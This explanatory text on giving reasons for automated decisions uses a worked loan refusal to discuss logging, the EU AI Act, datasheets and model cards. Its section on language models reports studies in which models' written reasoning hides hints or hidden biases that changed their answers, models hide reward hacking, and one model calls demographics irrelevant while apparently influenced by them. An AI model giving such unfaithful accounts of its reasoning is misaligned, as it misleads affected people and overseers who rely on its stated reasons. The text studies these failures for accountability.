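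*Reason-Giving in Administrative Law*, an analysis of 119 English court challenges between 2014 and 2018, found that public bodies rarely refused outright to explain their decisions. A more common problem is probably a statement that gives no reason. Brandes looked at 25 statements in which online platforms explained why they had restricted a user's content or account, as EU law obliges them to. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, so nobody reading them could tell whether the platforms were right. Most of the 18 only repeated the rule's category or described the process, and one platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", the French word for "empty". The best statement named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use, which its developer could check and dispute. The figure of 18 is rough because the sample is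 small and a language model did the grading before Brandes checked it.

### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can rank job applicants, recommend whether to pay a claim or summarise a file for a caseworker, and it can easily write fluent reasons in each case. Courts and legislators developed the duty to give reasons with human decision-makers in mind, as *Reasoned A(I)dministration* points out, so it is not obvious how the rule about when reasons must be given applies to a model.

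A language model generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it. If the model gives its ranking before its reasons, the written reasons cannot have shaped the ranking. They are an account written afterwards, even if only a second later. Many recent models instead write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. That text comes before the decision, so it would pass a test based only on dates. But courts care about dates because a person's notes from the time are good evidence of what that person relied on. A chain of thought is weaker evidence, because something it never mentions may have changed the answer.

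*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. If a model refused a loan because of the applicant's credit utilisation and surname, a letter that mentioned only utilisation would be incomplete, and one that cited low income would be unsound.

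When a person decides and a model only drafts the letter, the letter may not give the person's actual reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes predicting someone's decision, writing a plausible rationale for it and identifying what actually shaped it. Success at the first two does not prove that a model can do the third. A loan officer who refuses an application and asks a model to "write up the reasons", without stating them, will get a rationale that fits the file but may have nothing to do with why the officer refused.

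### Changing an input that should not matter

Researchers usually can't read a model's real reasons from its internal calculations, so they test its stated reasons by changing its input. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a different answer but should not affect the model's choice, such as a claim that a Stanford professor prefers option C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

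Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this design in 2025, as Young describes in *Lie to Me* (2026). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic and professional exams, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Some hints gave an opinion, some relied on a visual pattern, and others offered information that the model should not have had. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign of honesty. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

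Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of the six hints, making 41,832 runs in total. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the model's family and training method predicted them better than its size did. A deployer therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds for another, or that a larger model will acknowledge hints more often.

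By a keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the acknowledgment, though a short answer may simply leave out much of a long chain of thought. Either way, an applicant or caseworker who receives only the final answer is less likely to see the hint acknowledged.

Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement is difficult. In earlier work on the same 10,276 switched answers, Young found that three methods of classifying them gave rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint at all. No account lists every influence, and people also leave things out. The objection is a good reason not to call every omission a deception. It is less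 reassuring to a refused applicant, because the test counts only cases where the hint changed the answer. If a letter leaves out the factor that turned an approval into a refusal, the applicant is not told what they most needed to know.

The test can also miss a factor that influenced the decision. Suppose a model refuses an applicant who has a recent bankruptcy and high credit utilisation, and either would have been enough for a refusal. Changing only one doesn't change the outcome, so neither appears to matter. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) notes that no single factor is necessary in such a case. An auditor would have to change both at once to see their effect.

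### Results on hiring and lending

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions, which are closer to high-impact automated decisions than exam questions with planted hints are. A language model read a few files and proposed details that might influence a decision. For each detail, the software produced two versions of every file in the test, one that emphasised the detail and one that removed or reversed it. The researchers reported a hidden influence if the detail shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain, and if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

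In the loan test, adding a single sentence about religion led Claude Sonnet 4 to approve applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals across 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one response and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. A caseworker who read either response alone would have found it reasonable.

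Every hidden influence of gender that the researchers found favoured women, and every one of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. Other hidden influences had nothing to do with gender, race or ethnicity. For example, both Gemma 3 models had approval rates 3.3 to 4.8 points higher when the loan application suggested good English or used a formal tone. Most of the effects were about this size, so a model's stated financial reasons may be roughly right for most applicants. But nobody can tell from the text which applicants are the exceptions.

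The loan and admissions files were synthetic and the models date from 2025, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems. In a trial where the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain details, the method caught 85% of these hidden preferences and raised no false alarms when the model stated its preference openly.

However, the method treats any discussion of a detail as disclosure, even a denial that the detail matters. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics in loan cases and then called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the demographics influenced its decision anyway, its stated reasoning was false, which is worse than incomplete, but the method would have filtered that case out. The low number of hidden influences found in Grok is therefore weak evidence that its stated reasons are accurate.

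### Writing up another model's score

Lenders may prefer to keep their scoring formula and use a language model only to put its results into words. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested this arrangement on credit, staffing and student data. The language models received an adverse prediction and its SHAP values, the feature attributions discussed earlier, and had to turn them into prose. They nearly always stated the predicted probability correctly, but they made mistakes about which features had counted against the person. In 86% of those mistakes, the model attributed the adverse decision to a feature that had helped the person.

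Some errors came from the language models' prior associations. In a German credit dataset, the attribution counted having no checking account in the applicant's favour, although it sounds like a disadvantage. In other cases, nothing in the data seemed to support the adverse result, and the language model made up a reason. For the refused loan, a comparison with the barely approved applicant gives income a contribution of +0.2. A model that associates low income with refusal might still write that the applicant's income was too low. The applicant might then spend a year looking for better-paid work instead of paying down the card.

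More expensive models made fewer of these errors. The errors are also easy to catch, because the numbers in the attribution already have the correct signs. A simple program can compare each statement in the draft with those numbers before the letter goes out.

### Using a written reason safely

No such list of correct signs exists when the language model makes the decision itself, but a caseworker can still check much of what it writes. The caseworker can check a utilisation of 60% in the draft against the bureau file, and a cited threshold against the credit policy. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) similarly audits hiring systems by checking whether a model's assessments agree with the candidate's CV, and makes clear that agreement does not show how the model arrived at its answer. For benefits, *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* points to software that can verify whether a justification is consistent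 with the statute. Such software would catch a reason the law does not allow, but would miss a lawful reason that played no part in the decision.

Missing reasons are harder to spot than wrong ones. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* cites a 2026 benchmark in which judges asked to detect incomplete justifications of rule-based decisions did little better than chance. To find omissions, a deployer has to run many altered files through the system, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. The same applies to summaries. If changing an applicant's nationality causes a model to leave a recent pay rise out of its summary, the caseworker may give sincere reasons for a refusal that the omission caused.

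*Reason giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) argues that many public decisions should require a human to give reasons that respond to the affected person's arguments. This would help if the official really decides, rather than only signing the model's draft. An official who checks the facts, applies the rule and then adopts a reason from the draft has made a new decision, and that reason is now the official's own. The decision then rests on grounds that someone can defend in court, however the model produced its draft.

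Deployers can also design the process so that the stated reason produces the result. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into computer code, and running the code gives the answer. The method suits a loan formula, which is already in a form that can be coded, but not open-ended judgements that nobody can express as code. The lender could have a language model read the payslips and enter an income of €30,000, then let the formula calculate the score. If the model misread a payslip, the applicant could find the wrong figure and recalculate the score.

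## Tracing a decision through its records

The refused applicant can recalculate the score only if the lender kept the figures used, and can correct a wrong figure only by finding out where it came from. The lender therefore needs to record every step from the source data to the refusal letter. Here is such a record for the refused loan, with invented dates.

| What the lender keeps | Entry for this refusal | What a reviewer can test |
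|---|---|---|
| Data source and time | Three payslips; bureau file fetched on 9 June at 10:14 | Does the file match what the bureau and the applicant hold? |
| Transformations | Card debts of €6,000 divided by card limits of €10,000, giving 60% | Is the arithmetic right, and did every item belong in it? |
| Model version and settings | Version 3.2, with weights 0.04, −0.05 and 0.2 | Does this version give the same score again? |
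| Score | −1 | Does it match the figure the officer saw? |
| Threshold and rules in force | Threshold of 1 since 1 March, approved by the credit committee; no business rule applied | Was this the rule on 9 June, and who had authority to set it? |
| Human action | Officer opened the file at 11:02 and confirmed the refusal at 11:03 | Did the officer have time to check anything? |
| Notice | Letter of 10 June giving high credit utilisation as the reason | Does the stated reason match the steps above? |

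A reviewer can work back through this record from the letter. Entering 30, 60 and 4 into version 3.2 gives −1 again, so the model worked as the lender built it to. Dividing 6,000 by 10,000 does give 60%. But the €10,000 limit, which looked like one card's, is the total for two cards in the bureau's file. One has a balance of €600 and a limit of €4,000. The other has a balance of €5,400 and a limit of €6,000. The bureau lists this second card as open and last updated its entry on 31 March. The applicant has a letter from the card company confirming that the applicant paid off this card and closed it on 2 April.

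Without the closed card, utilisation is 600 / 4,000, or 15%. The remaining card is the older one, so the four years of credit history stand, and the score becomes

z = 0.04 × 30 − 0.05 × 15 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2 − 0.75 + 0.8 = 1.25

This is above the threshold of 1 and corresponds to a repayment probability of about 78%. The lender should have approved the loan.

No feature attribution would have revealed the mistake. The attribution gave utilisation a contribution of −1.5 relative to the average applicant and ranked it as the leading reason for refusal, which was accurate for the file the model received. With the correct figure, utilisation contributes +0.75, so it should have counted in the applicant's favour. The counterfactual would have set a target of 20% utilisation, when the applicant's was already 15%. Both methods point to the figure worth checking, but only the bureau's file and the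 card company's letter could show that it was wrong.

The detail in a record determines which mistakes anyone can find later. If the lender had stored only the 60%, a reviewer would have repeated the calculation, got −1 and closed the case. It also matters when the data is saved. If the lender had kept no copy and fetched the file again in September, the bureau might have removed the closed card by then, leaving no way to tell why the lender had refused someone with a utilisation of 15%.

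### From engineering records to reviewability

Software engineers often use "traceability" in a narrower sense. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) reports that the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines it as how far someone can establish relationships between items, especially where one came before the other, such as a requirement and a later test. Organisations approximate this with ticket and build numbers. A lender could use such numbers to link the letter to the score and the score to version 3.2 without recording why it wanted a model that counts credit utilisation.

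Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, argues that people must also be able to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, so that the records explain why it behaves as it does. Kroll compared how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the term "traceability", derived software requirements from them, and matched those requirements with existing tools. The comparison exposed gaps between what the principle demands and what practitioners can do. In the loan case, the mechanical records can show that the lender followed its rule, but only records of purpose would show that the developer had designed the formula for mortgages and the lender was using it for car loans.

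Reviewability, the framework of Cobbe and colleagues, turns a similar idea into a method for deciding what to keep. It divides the four stages of automated decision-making into twelve steps:

- Commissioning covers procurement, defining the problem and assessing the likely impact. The lender would keep its contract with the software supplier and its reasons for wanting a score.
- Model building covers data collection, preparation, training and testing, including the options that developers tried and dropped.
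- Decision-making covers deployment, use and consequences. All seven entries in the table belong here.
- Investigation covers audits and disclosures, with a note of who saw which records and why.

At each stage, the organisation works out who may have to account to whom, then chooses records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to that audience. The records from the first two stages are the same for every applicant, so the lender can prepare them once.

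Cobbe and colleagues model the framework on English court reviews, in which a court asks whether an official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and whether the information was factually accurate. A court could check the same things in an automated decision by looking at which inputs the developers chose and what data went in. A public body that relied on the closed card would fail the accuracy test, however well anyone understood its model. Cobbe and colleagues propose examining private lenders' processes in the same way, but not holding the lenders to these legal standards.

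They also insist on recording what people actually did, because daily practice often departs from the manual. The lender's manual may require an officer to examine every refusal, but the log shows that this officer took about a minute. Partial records can also mislead. If the lender had detailed logs of its model but nothing about the bureau's data, an investigator would probably spend weeks looking for a fault in the model.

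### Data that crosses between organisations

The error in the loan file probably began with the card company, which closed the account but may never have told the bureau. The lender cannot confirm this from its records, which start with the file that arrived on 9 June. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, observe that people usually lose sight of data once it passes from one organisation or software component to another. They propose tracking the chain from a decision's inputs to its later effects. For each transfer of personal data, the sender and the recipient would record the time, the parties, the legal basis and any conditions on use.

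The motive is partly legal. Under the GDPR, organisations may use personal data only in ways compatible with the purpose it was collected for, and a lender that buys data cannot check this without knowing how the seller got it.

Provenance also helps after someone finds an error. Suppose the bureau sent the same file to a landlord and a phone company in May. Correcting the bureau's current entry does not change their copies, and the applicant may not know they exist. A record of recipients would let the bureau send each of them the correction, and the landlord could then reconsider anyone it had turned down because of the file.

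Singh and colleagues left much of the engineering for their proposal to later research. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that work in this field sets out what organisations should be able to trace but has not mapped where tracing fails in the live recommendation system of a very large platform. There is likewise little evidence on how well such tracing works across a credit bureau, its data suppliers and hundreds of lenders.

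### Proving that the rule came first

A lender that keeps its own records could change them after a complaint. If it wrongly refused an applicant who scored 0.8 when the threshold was 0.5, it could change the recorded threshold to 1 to make the refusal look correct. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes preventing this with cryptographic commitments, which work like a sealed and dated envelope.

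The lender writes its weights, threshold and business rules into a file and adds a long random number. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one digit of the threshold would produce a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file that produces the same string. On 1 March the lender publishes the string, perhaps in a newspaper, or sends it to a regulator. If an applicant sues in July, the lender gives the court the file, and the court hashes it and compares the result with the March string. The random number stops a competitor from working out the secret rule by hashing one plausible threshold after another until a string matches.

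The lender can make separate commitments to the applicant's data and to the outcome. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that applying the committed rule to the committed data gives the committed outcome, without revealing any of the three. It can also show that the rule has a property, such as giving the same score if the applicant's gender were reversed. In Houston, SAS could have used such a proof to show that it had evaluated every teacher by the same method while keeping its code secret. The teachers would still have needed their own data to look for mistakes.

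The refused loan would have passed all of these tests, because the lender applied the right rule to a utilisation of 60% and reached the right result for that figure. A commitment preserves a figure whether or not it is true, and it does not show that a rule is lawful. Australia's government could have committed to its unlawful rule of dividing annual incomes by 26 before it sent the first Robodebt letter. A lender can also lose the file or refuse to produce it. It would then be clear that something was wrong, but not what, and a court could presume that the file would have counted against the lender.

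Commitments are most useful for choices that an organisation could otherwise make after seeing the case. For example, the lender could include the baseline for a feature attribution in the committed file.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, covers high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) interprets this requirement as calling for enough traceability to identify risky situations and reconstruct how the system functioned.

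Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the summary in *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty, with the same minimum, for the logs they control. Under Article 18, developers must keep the technical documentation, which describes the system as a whole, for ten years. Financial institutions must keep their logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

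Six months is short for someone who wants to challenge a decision. An employer might use a high-risk system to reject a job applicant in January. If the applicant learns in September that the system had been rejecting older people, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log. The developer's description of the system would be kept for years, but it could not show how the system handled this person's application.

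Recital 71 of the Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), may help explain the short period. It justifies records by the need to trace systems, verify their compliance and monitor their operation, but does not mention challenges by individuals.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the Act's recording duty and still fail to support human oversight under Article 14, if nobody can tell from it how the recorded events bear on the question at issue. The entries for 11:02 and 11:03 show when the officer opened and confirmed the file, but not whether the officer noticed that the card balance was more than two months old. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) gives a fuller checklist that includes the history of the system's datasets, a policy on deleting records, and version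 control so that someone can reproduce earlier states of the system.

### Several agents, changing models and outputs that vary

The loan formula is one model that gives the same answer every time. Many newer systems divide the work among several AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence. Suppose one agent reads the payslips, a second summarises the bureau file, a third applies the credit policy and a fourth drafts the letter. If the second agent left the date of the file's last update out of its summary, the third agent's log would contain nothing unusual, because that agent correctly applied the policy to the summary it received.

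*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that in such arrangements no single log contains the complete decision, and the evidence needed to reconstruct it is scattered among the agents. The paper suggests a common protocol for tracing work between agents but leaves specifying it to future research. In the meantime, a lender could give each application one case number and have every agent log the exact text it received and passed on, with the time and the person or organisation it was acting for. The lender could then trace the missing date by comparing what the second agent received with what it passed on.

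According to *Right to History* (2026), Article 12 implicitly assumes that a provider controls the log, but an agent running on someone's own computer may have no such provider. A landlord who screens tenants with an agent on a laptop would hold the only log and could delete it.

Model updates cause a different problem. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the system's configuration at the time among the things that must be recoverable for a decision to be traceable. For the loan formula, the lender can do this by storing a few numbers. A deployer that uses a language model over the internet usually cannot store the model, and the vendor may alter or withdraw it. The deployer can keep the exact model name, the settings, its instructions to the model, any documents it supplied and the full output. It can also negotiate a contract that requires the vendor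 to keep old versions available for as long as people can challenge decisions. It would still rely on the vendor's word that the named version was the one that ran. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* finds that the AI Act suggests a need for proof of the model version but does not yet define what would count as proof.

Even the same version of a language model may give a different answer when run again on the same input, because these models usually choose each piece of text partly at random. Kroll and colleagues recommend deriving all of a program's random choices from one recorded number, called a seed, so that anyone with the seed can repeat the run. This works well for a lottery but may not be enough for a language model on shared hardware, where tiny rounding differences can depend on what else the hardware is processing. Those differences can change a word, which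 can alter everything after it.

When a model can give different answers to the same file, the stored output is the only evidence of what it produced at the time, but repeated runs can show how typical that output was. If a reviewer submits the file 100 times and the model recommends refusal 98 times, the original refusal was at least typical. If it recommends refusal 55 times, the result was close to chance, and the applicant has good grounds for complaint whatever reason appeared in the letter. The log has to include every run made before the decision, because otherwise an officer could rerun the model until it recommended refusal and file only that answer.

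### What the record of one decision should answer

Even with complete logs, a reviewer has to piece together how a single refusal happened. Brandes proposes putting that account in one record, written at the time of the decision. Such a record is sufficient if it is true and if someone with only the record and the items it cites can explain the result, see what it may and may not be relied on for, re-derive it, and challenge it. If nobody can re-derive a decision, as with some language model outputs, the record may state that and give the reason.

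Brandes derives ten questions from these uses by asking what a reader could no longer do if the record lacked the answer to one of them. The answers below are for the refused loan.

| Question | Answer in the loan record |
|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | The applicant claimed to qualify for the loan |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | The lender had to choose a threshold, and an officer could overrule the score |
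| What material did the decision rest on? | Three payslips and the bureau file of 9 June |
| Who or what decided? | The loan officer, using the score |
| Under which rule, and how applied? | Version 3.2 gave −1, below the threshold of 1 |
| What was the result, and how far does it reach? | Refusal of this application only |
| What does the result not establish? | That the applicant would fail to repay, or that other lenders should refuse |
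| What must remain true for it to hold? | The card balances in the bureau file are correct |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | The score, yes; the officer's judgement, no |
| Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds? | The complaints desk, with evidence of a wrong figure or a misapplied rule |

The eighth answer would have helped this applicant most, because it names the assumption that turned out to be false. Lenders rarely include such assumptions in a refusal letter.

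Brandes had earlier written a machine-readable format for these records and tested which faults automatic checks could catch. Starting from three invented records, about a dataset label, the release of an image and a change in a clinical trial registry, Brandes made 164 defective versions with one fault each. The format's built-in check rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section but accepted the other 113, which had empty answers, missing specialist fields or contradictions. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Three additional checks, which Brandes had designed to catch the remaining faults, caught them all. Because Brandes wrote the format, the records, the faults and the checks, the result of 51 out of 164 can't be used to estimate how many faults such a check would catch in a real office.

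Two other records are more instructive. In the first, Brandes changed a split vote among annotators into a unanimous one, and the false record passed every check. Only a separate log not written by the decision-maker could have exposed it. The second record was accurate, but the system had misapplied its own rule. It also passed, although a reader could find the mistake by applying the stated rule to the stated evidence. The loan record shares features of both. It accurately reports what the lender received, but a letter from the card company was needed to show that the file was wrong.

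The 25 platform statements discussed earlier came from the public database that the EU's Digital Services Act requires, whose format has 35 fields. Brandes found that these fields can fully answer four of the ten questions and partly answer two. No field records why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it, or how to challenge it. Platforms could have addressed these points in free text, but only two of the 25 statements mentioned any of them. The format does have a field for why an item fell under the rule, but 18 statements gave no such reason. Under a stricter reading that Brandes adopted partway through, the count was 24.

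No independent person repeated the language model's grading, and 23 of the 25 statements came from one day. The missing route of challenge may not be a failure by the platforms, because the Act requires them to put that information in the message they send to the user, which Brandes did not examine. The result for the 18 is harder to excuse, since those platforms had a field for the explanation and used it for something else.

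### How people respond to record-keeping

Staff may have their own reasons to falsify records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% worked for organisations that recorded information about their systems automatically, and 47% for organisations that still kept some records by hand. Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the change positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful with customers' details or took documentation more seriously.

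Twenty-three respondents had seen employees resist or try to evade record-keeping. One reported that people had altered information in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Auditors could have detected this from a log that preserved every change with its time and author, but not from one that stored only the latest values.

Respondents came from an online panel, and most had five years of experience or less, so the percentages may not hold for banks or benefit offices. The single account of bulk changes shows that such falsification happens, but not how often.

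One reason for resistance is that employers use the same records to watch their staff. Almost half of respondents (47%) said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one described an "Orwellian feeling". An auditor needs figures like the loan officer's one minute with the file to judge whether human review is real. If managers also use them to rank officers by speed, officers will hurry, and if managers use them to punish haste, officers may leave files open when they aren't reading them. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations restrict the use of such records for monitoring workers.

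Detailed records also carry risks for applicants. A record detailed enough to expose the closed card contains payslips, debts and perhaps an address history, and a leak could hurt the people the record was meant to protect. Cobbe and colleagues warn that police and surveillance agencies may also take an interest in such collections. Data protection law generally requires organisations to collect no more than they need and keep it no longer than necessary, which conflicts with keeping everything in case someone complains. But deleting data can hamper oversight. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police face recognition system that, to protect privacy, deleted the images of people it did not recognise. This made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

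A lender can reduce the conflict by matching the retention period to the time limit for complaints and by restricting and logging access to the files. It could also delete the bureau file early and keep only its hash. A reviewer could then use the hash to confirm that the bureau's copy matches the file the lender used, unless the bureau had deleted its copy too.

Storage costs little for a system like the lender's. At 200 kilobytes per application, 100,000 applications a year take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Systems that log every operation can need far more, and Chappidi and colleagues mention mobile apps that produce gigabytes of audit data within minutes. The lender's larger expense is staff time. If officers spent five minutes writing up each application, they would spend more than 8,300 hours a year on it, and many would soon be pasting in the same sentence. The lender would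 get better records if software filled in the figures and officers wrote only when they overruled the score or an applicant disputed a fact.

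## Documenting intended use and limits

A reviewer can learn from the record of the refused loan that version 3.2 of the model gave a score of −1. To judge that score, the reviewer also needs to know what the developer built that version to predict, which borrowers' records were used to build it, how well it works for people with short credit histories, and when a lender should not use it. These facts are the same for every applicant, so the developer can document them once for the whole system.

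Such a document can change the outcome of a single case. Suppose the developer had found in tests that old card balances made the score unreliable, and had told lenders not to use balances more than 45 days old. The bureau last updated its entry for the closed card on 31 March, 70 days before the lender fetched the file. A loan officer who knew the limit would have asked for a newer balance, and the lender would have calculated the correct score of 1.25 and approved the loan. Even if the officer had missed the limit, the applicant could have used just the dates of the update and the fetch to prove that the lender used the model outside its stated conditions.

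### Datasheets for datasets

Electronics manufacturers supply each component with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that dataset creators provide a similar sheet by answering seven groups of questions.

| Part of the datasheet | What the creators answer | What it could reveal about the loan model |
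|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, for whom and with whose money | Someone collected the data to price mortgages, not car loans |
| Composition | What each entry represents, what is missing, known errors, and which groups of people appear | It contains no repayment results for refused applicants |
| Collection process | How and when they got the data, and whether the people in it knew and consented | All the loans date from years of low unemployment |
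| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed, and whether they kept the raw data | One late instalment counted as a failure to repay |
| Uses | Earlier uses, possible uses, and tasks to avoid | The creators advise against scoring first-time borrowers |
| Distribution | Who may have the data, and under what licence | The lender has no right to use it |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how users hear of updates | Corrections at the bureau never reach the training data |

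Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read the datasheet questions before they collect any data, because the answers may change what they do. For the same reason, they oppose generating datasheets automatically. When they tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics that had their own section. Gebru and colleagues therefore spread those questions across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones, such as whether people had consented.

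Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. The dataset's creators cannot foresee every misuse, and they may be unable to check for bias if they lack information on people's ethnicity or age.

Later proposals have mostly added to the format. Google made a shorter version called a data card, and IBM proposed factsheets for whole AI services. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) adds a few questions about security. *AI Data Development* (2025) turns the answers into scores, with 1 point for a clear statement of purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. A scorer can award that point without knowing whether the statement is true. Datasheets are still recommended, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations not to admit any training dataset to their registers without one.

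### Model cards

A model card describes the trained model in one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) suggested nine sections. The entries on the right are invented for the lender's model.

| Section | What the developer describes | Entry for version 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, contact | A weighted sum of three inputs |
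| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Personal loans; not mortgages or tenant screening |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Length of credit history; age of card balances |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, thresholds and uncertainty | Share of borrowers who repay at each score |
| Evaluation data | The test data, and why the developer chose them | Loans made a year after the training data |
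| Training data | The same details, or at least the mix of groups if the data are confidential | Past borrowers only |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | At a score of 1, 73% repay overall, but 80% of those with under five years of history do |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps against them | Recent immigrants tend to have short histories |
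| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | Do not use card balances over 45 days old |

An applicant can use the results by group to argue that their score is too low, whereas a feature attribution would show only that a short history lowered it. A repayment rate of 80% corresponds to log-odds of about 1.4, so the model underrates borrowers with short histories by about 0.4 points at that score. If the gap is similar at slightly lower scores, an applicant with four years of history and a score of 0.8 is as likely to repay as a typical borrower with a score of 1.2, whom the lender would approve.

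One of the two sample cards by Mitchell and colleagues describes software that rates how "toxic" an online comment is. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so a card for one version can mislead people who use another. The card's section on intended use rules out fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals.

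Mitchell and colleagues list affected people among a card's readers, because they might use it to pursue a remedy. They also want the developer to state any decision threshold and the reasons for it. In the loan case, the lender set the threshold, so the developer could at most show how the model performs at several thresholds. The lender would have to add its own reasons. A card's reliability also depends on the people who write it. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that any standard format could prevent misleading cards, and they also recommend outside audits.

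### What the AI Act requires developers to write

The EU's AI Act requires similar documents for high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. It distinguishes the documents developers prepare for authorities from those they give to deployers.

For authorities, Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and the developer must keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents:

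- the intended purpose, the versions, and how the system works with other software and hardware
- the general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people the system will assess
- the training data, where they came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them, which the annex describes in terms of "datasheets"
- the tests, with dated and signed reports, and the reasons for choosing those measures of performance
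- expected accuracy, overall and for particular groups, with foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of discrimination
- human oversight, risk management, cybersecurity, later changes, and the plan for monitoring the system in use

The developer also lists the technical standards it applied and encloses its formal declaration that the system complies with the Act.

Article 13 requires developers to give deployers instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The developer must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy a deployer can expect, circumstances that could create risks (including foreseeable misuse), and the input data the system needs. The developer must also explain how to interpret the output, oversee the system, maintain it and collect its logs, and must report performance for specific groups where appropriate. Features that help explain an output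 must be described only "where applicable", so a developer whose model has none does not have to describe any.

Article 26 obliges deployers to follow these instructions. A 45-day limit on card balances would then be a condition of lawful use, and a regulator could check it against the lender's logs. Neither Article 11 nor Article 13 gives the refused applicant a copy of anything. (Colorado has also legislated for a duty on developers to inform deployers.)

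These duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply to credit scoring and job screening from 2 December 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The amendment also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for somewhat larger "small mid-caps". Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports a European Commission estimate that extending the lighter regime to small mid-caps would save them €2.5 million. Company size is a questionable basis for this relief, because a firm with 20 employees can sell a scoring tool that lenders use on a million people.

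### State v. Loomis

When a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis, his court file contained a written warning about intended use. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge could still take the dropped charges into account.

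A report prepared for Eric Loomis's sentencing included his scores from COMPAS, a tool that rates a person's risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing them with similar people. The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place and manage offenders and plan their treatment. According to the judgment (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, FindLaw), Loomis scored high on all three scales, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending.

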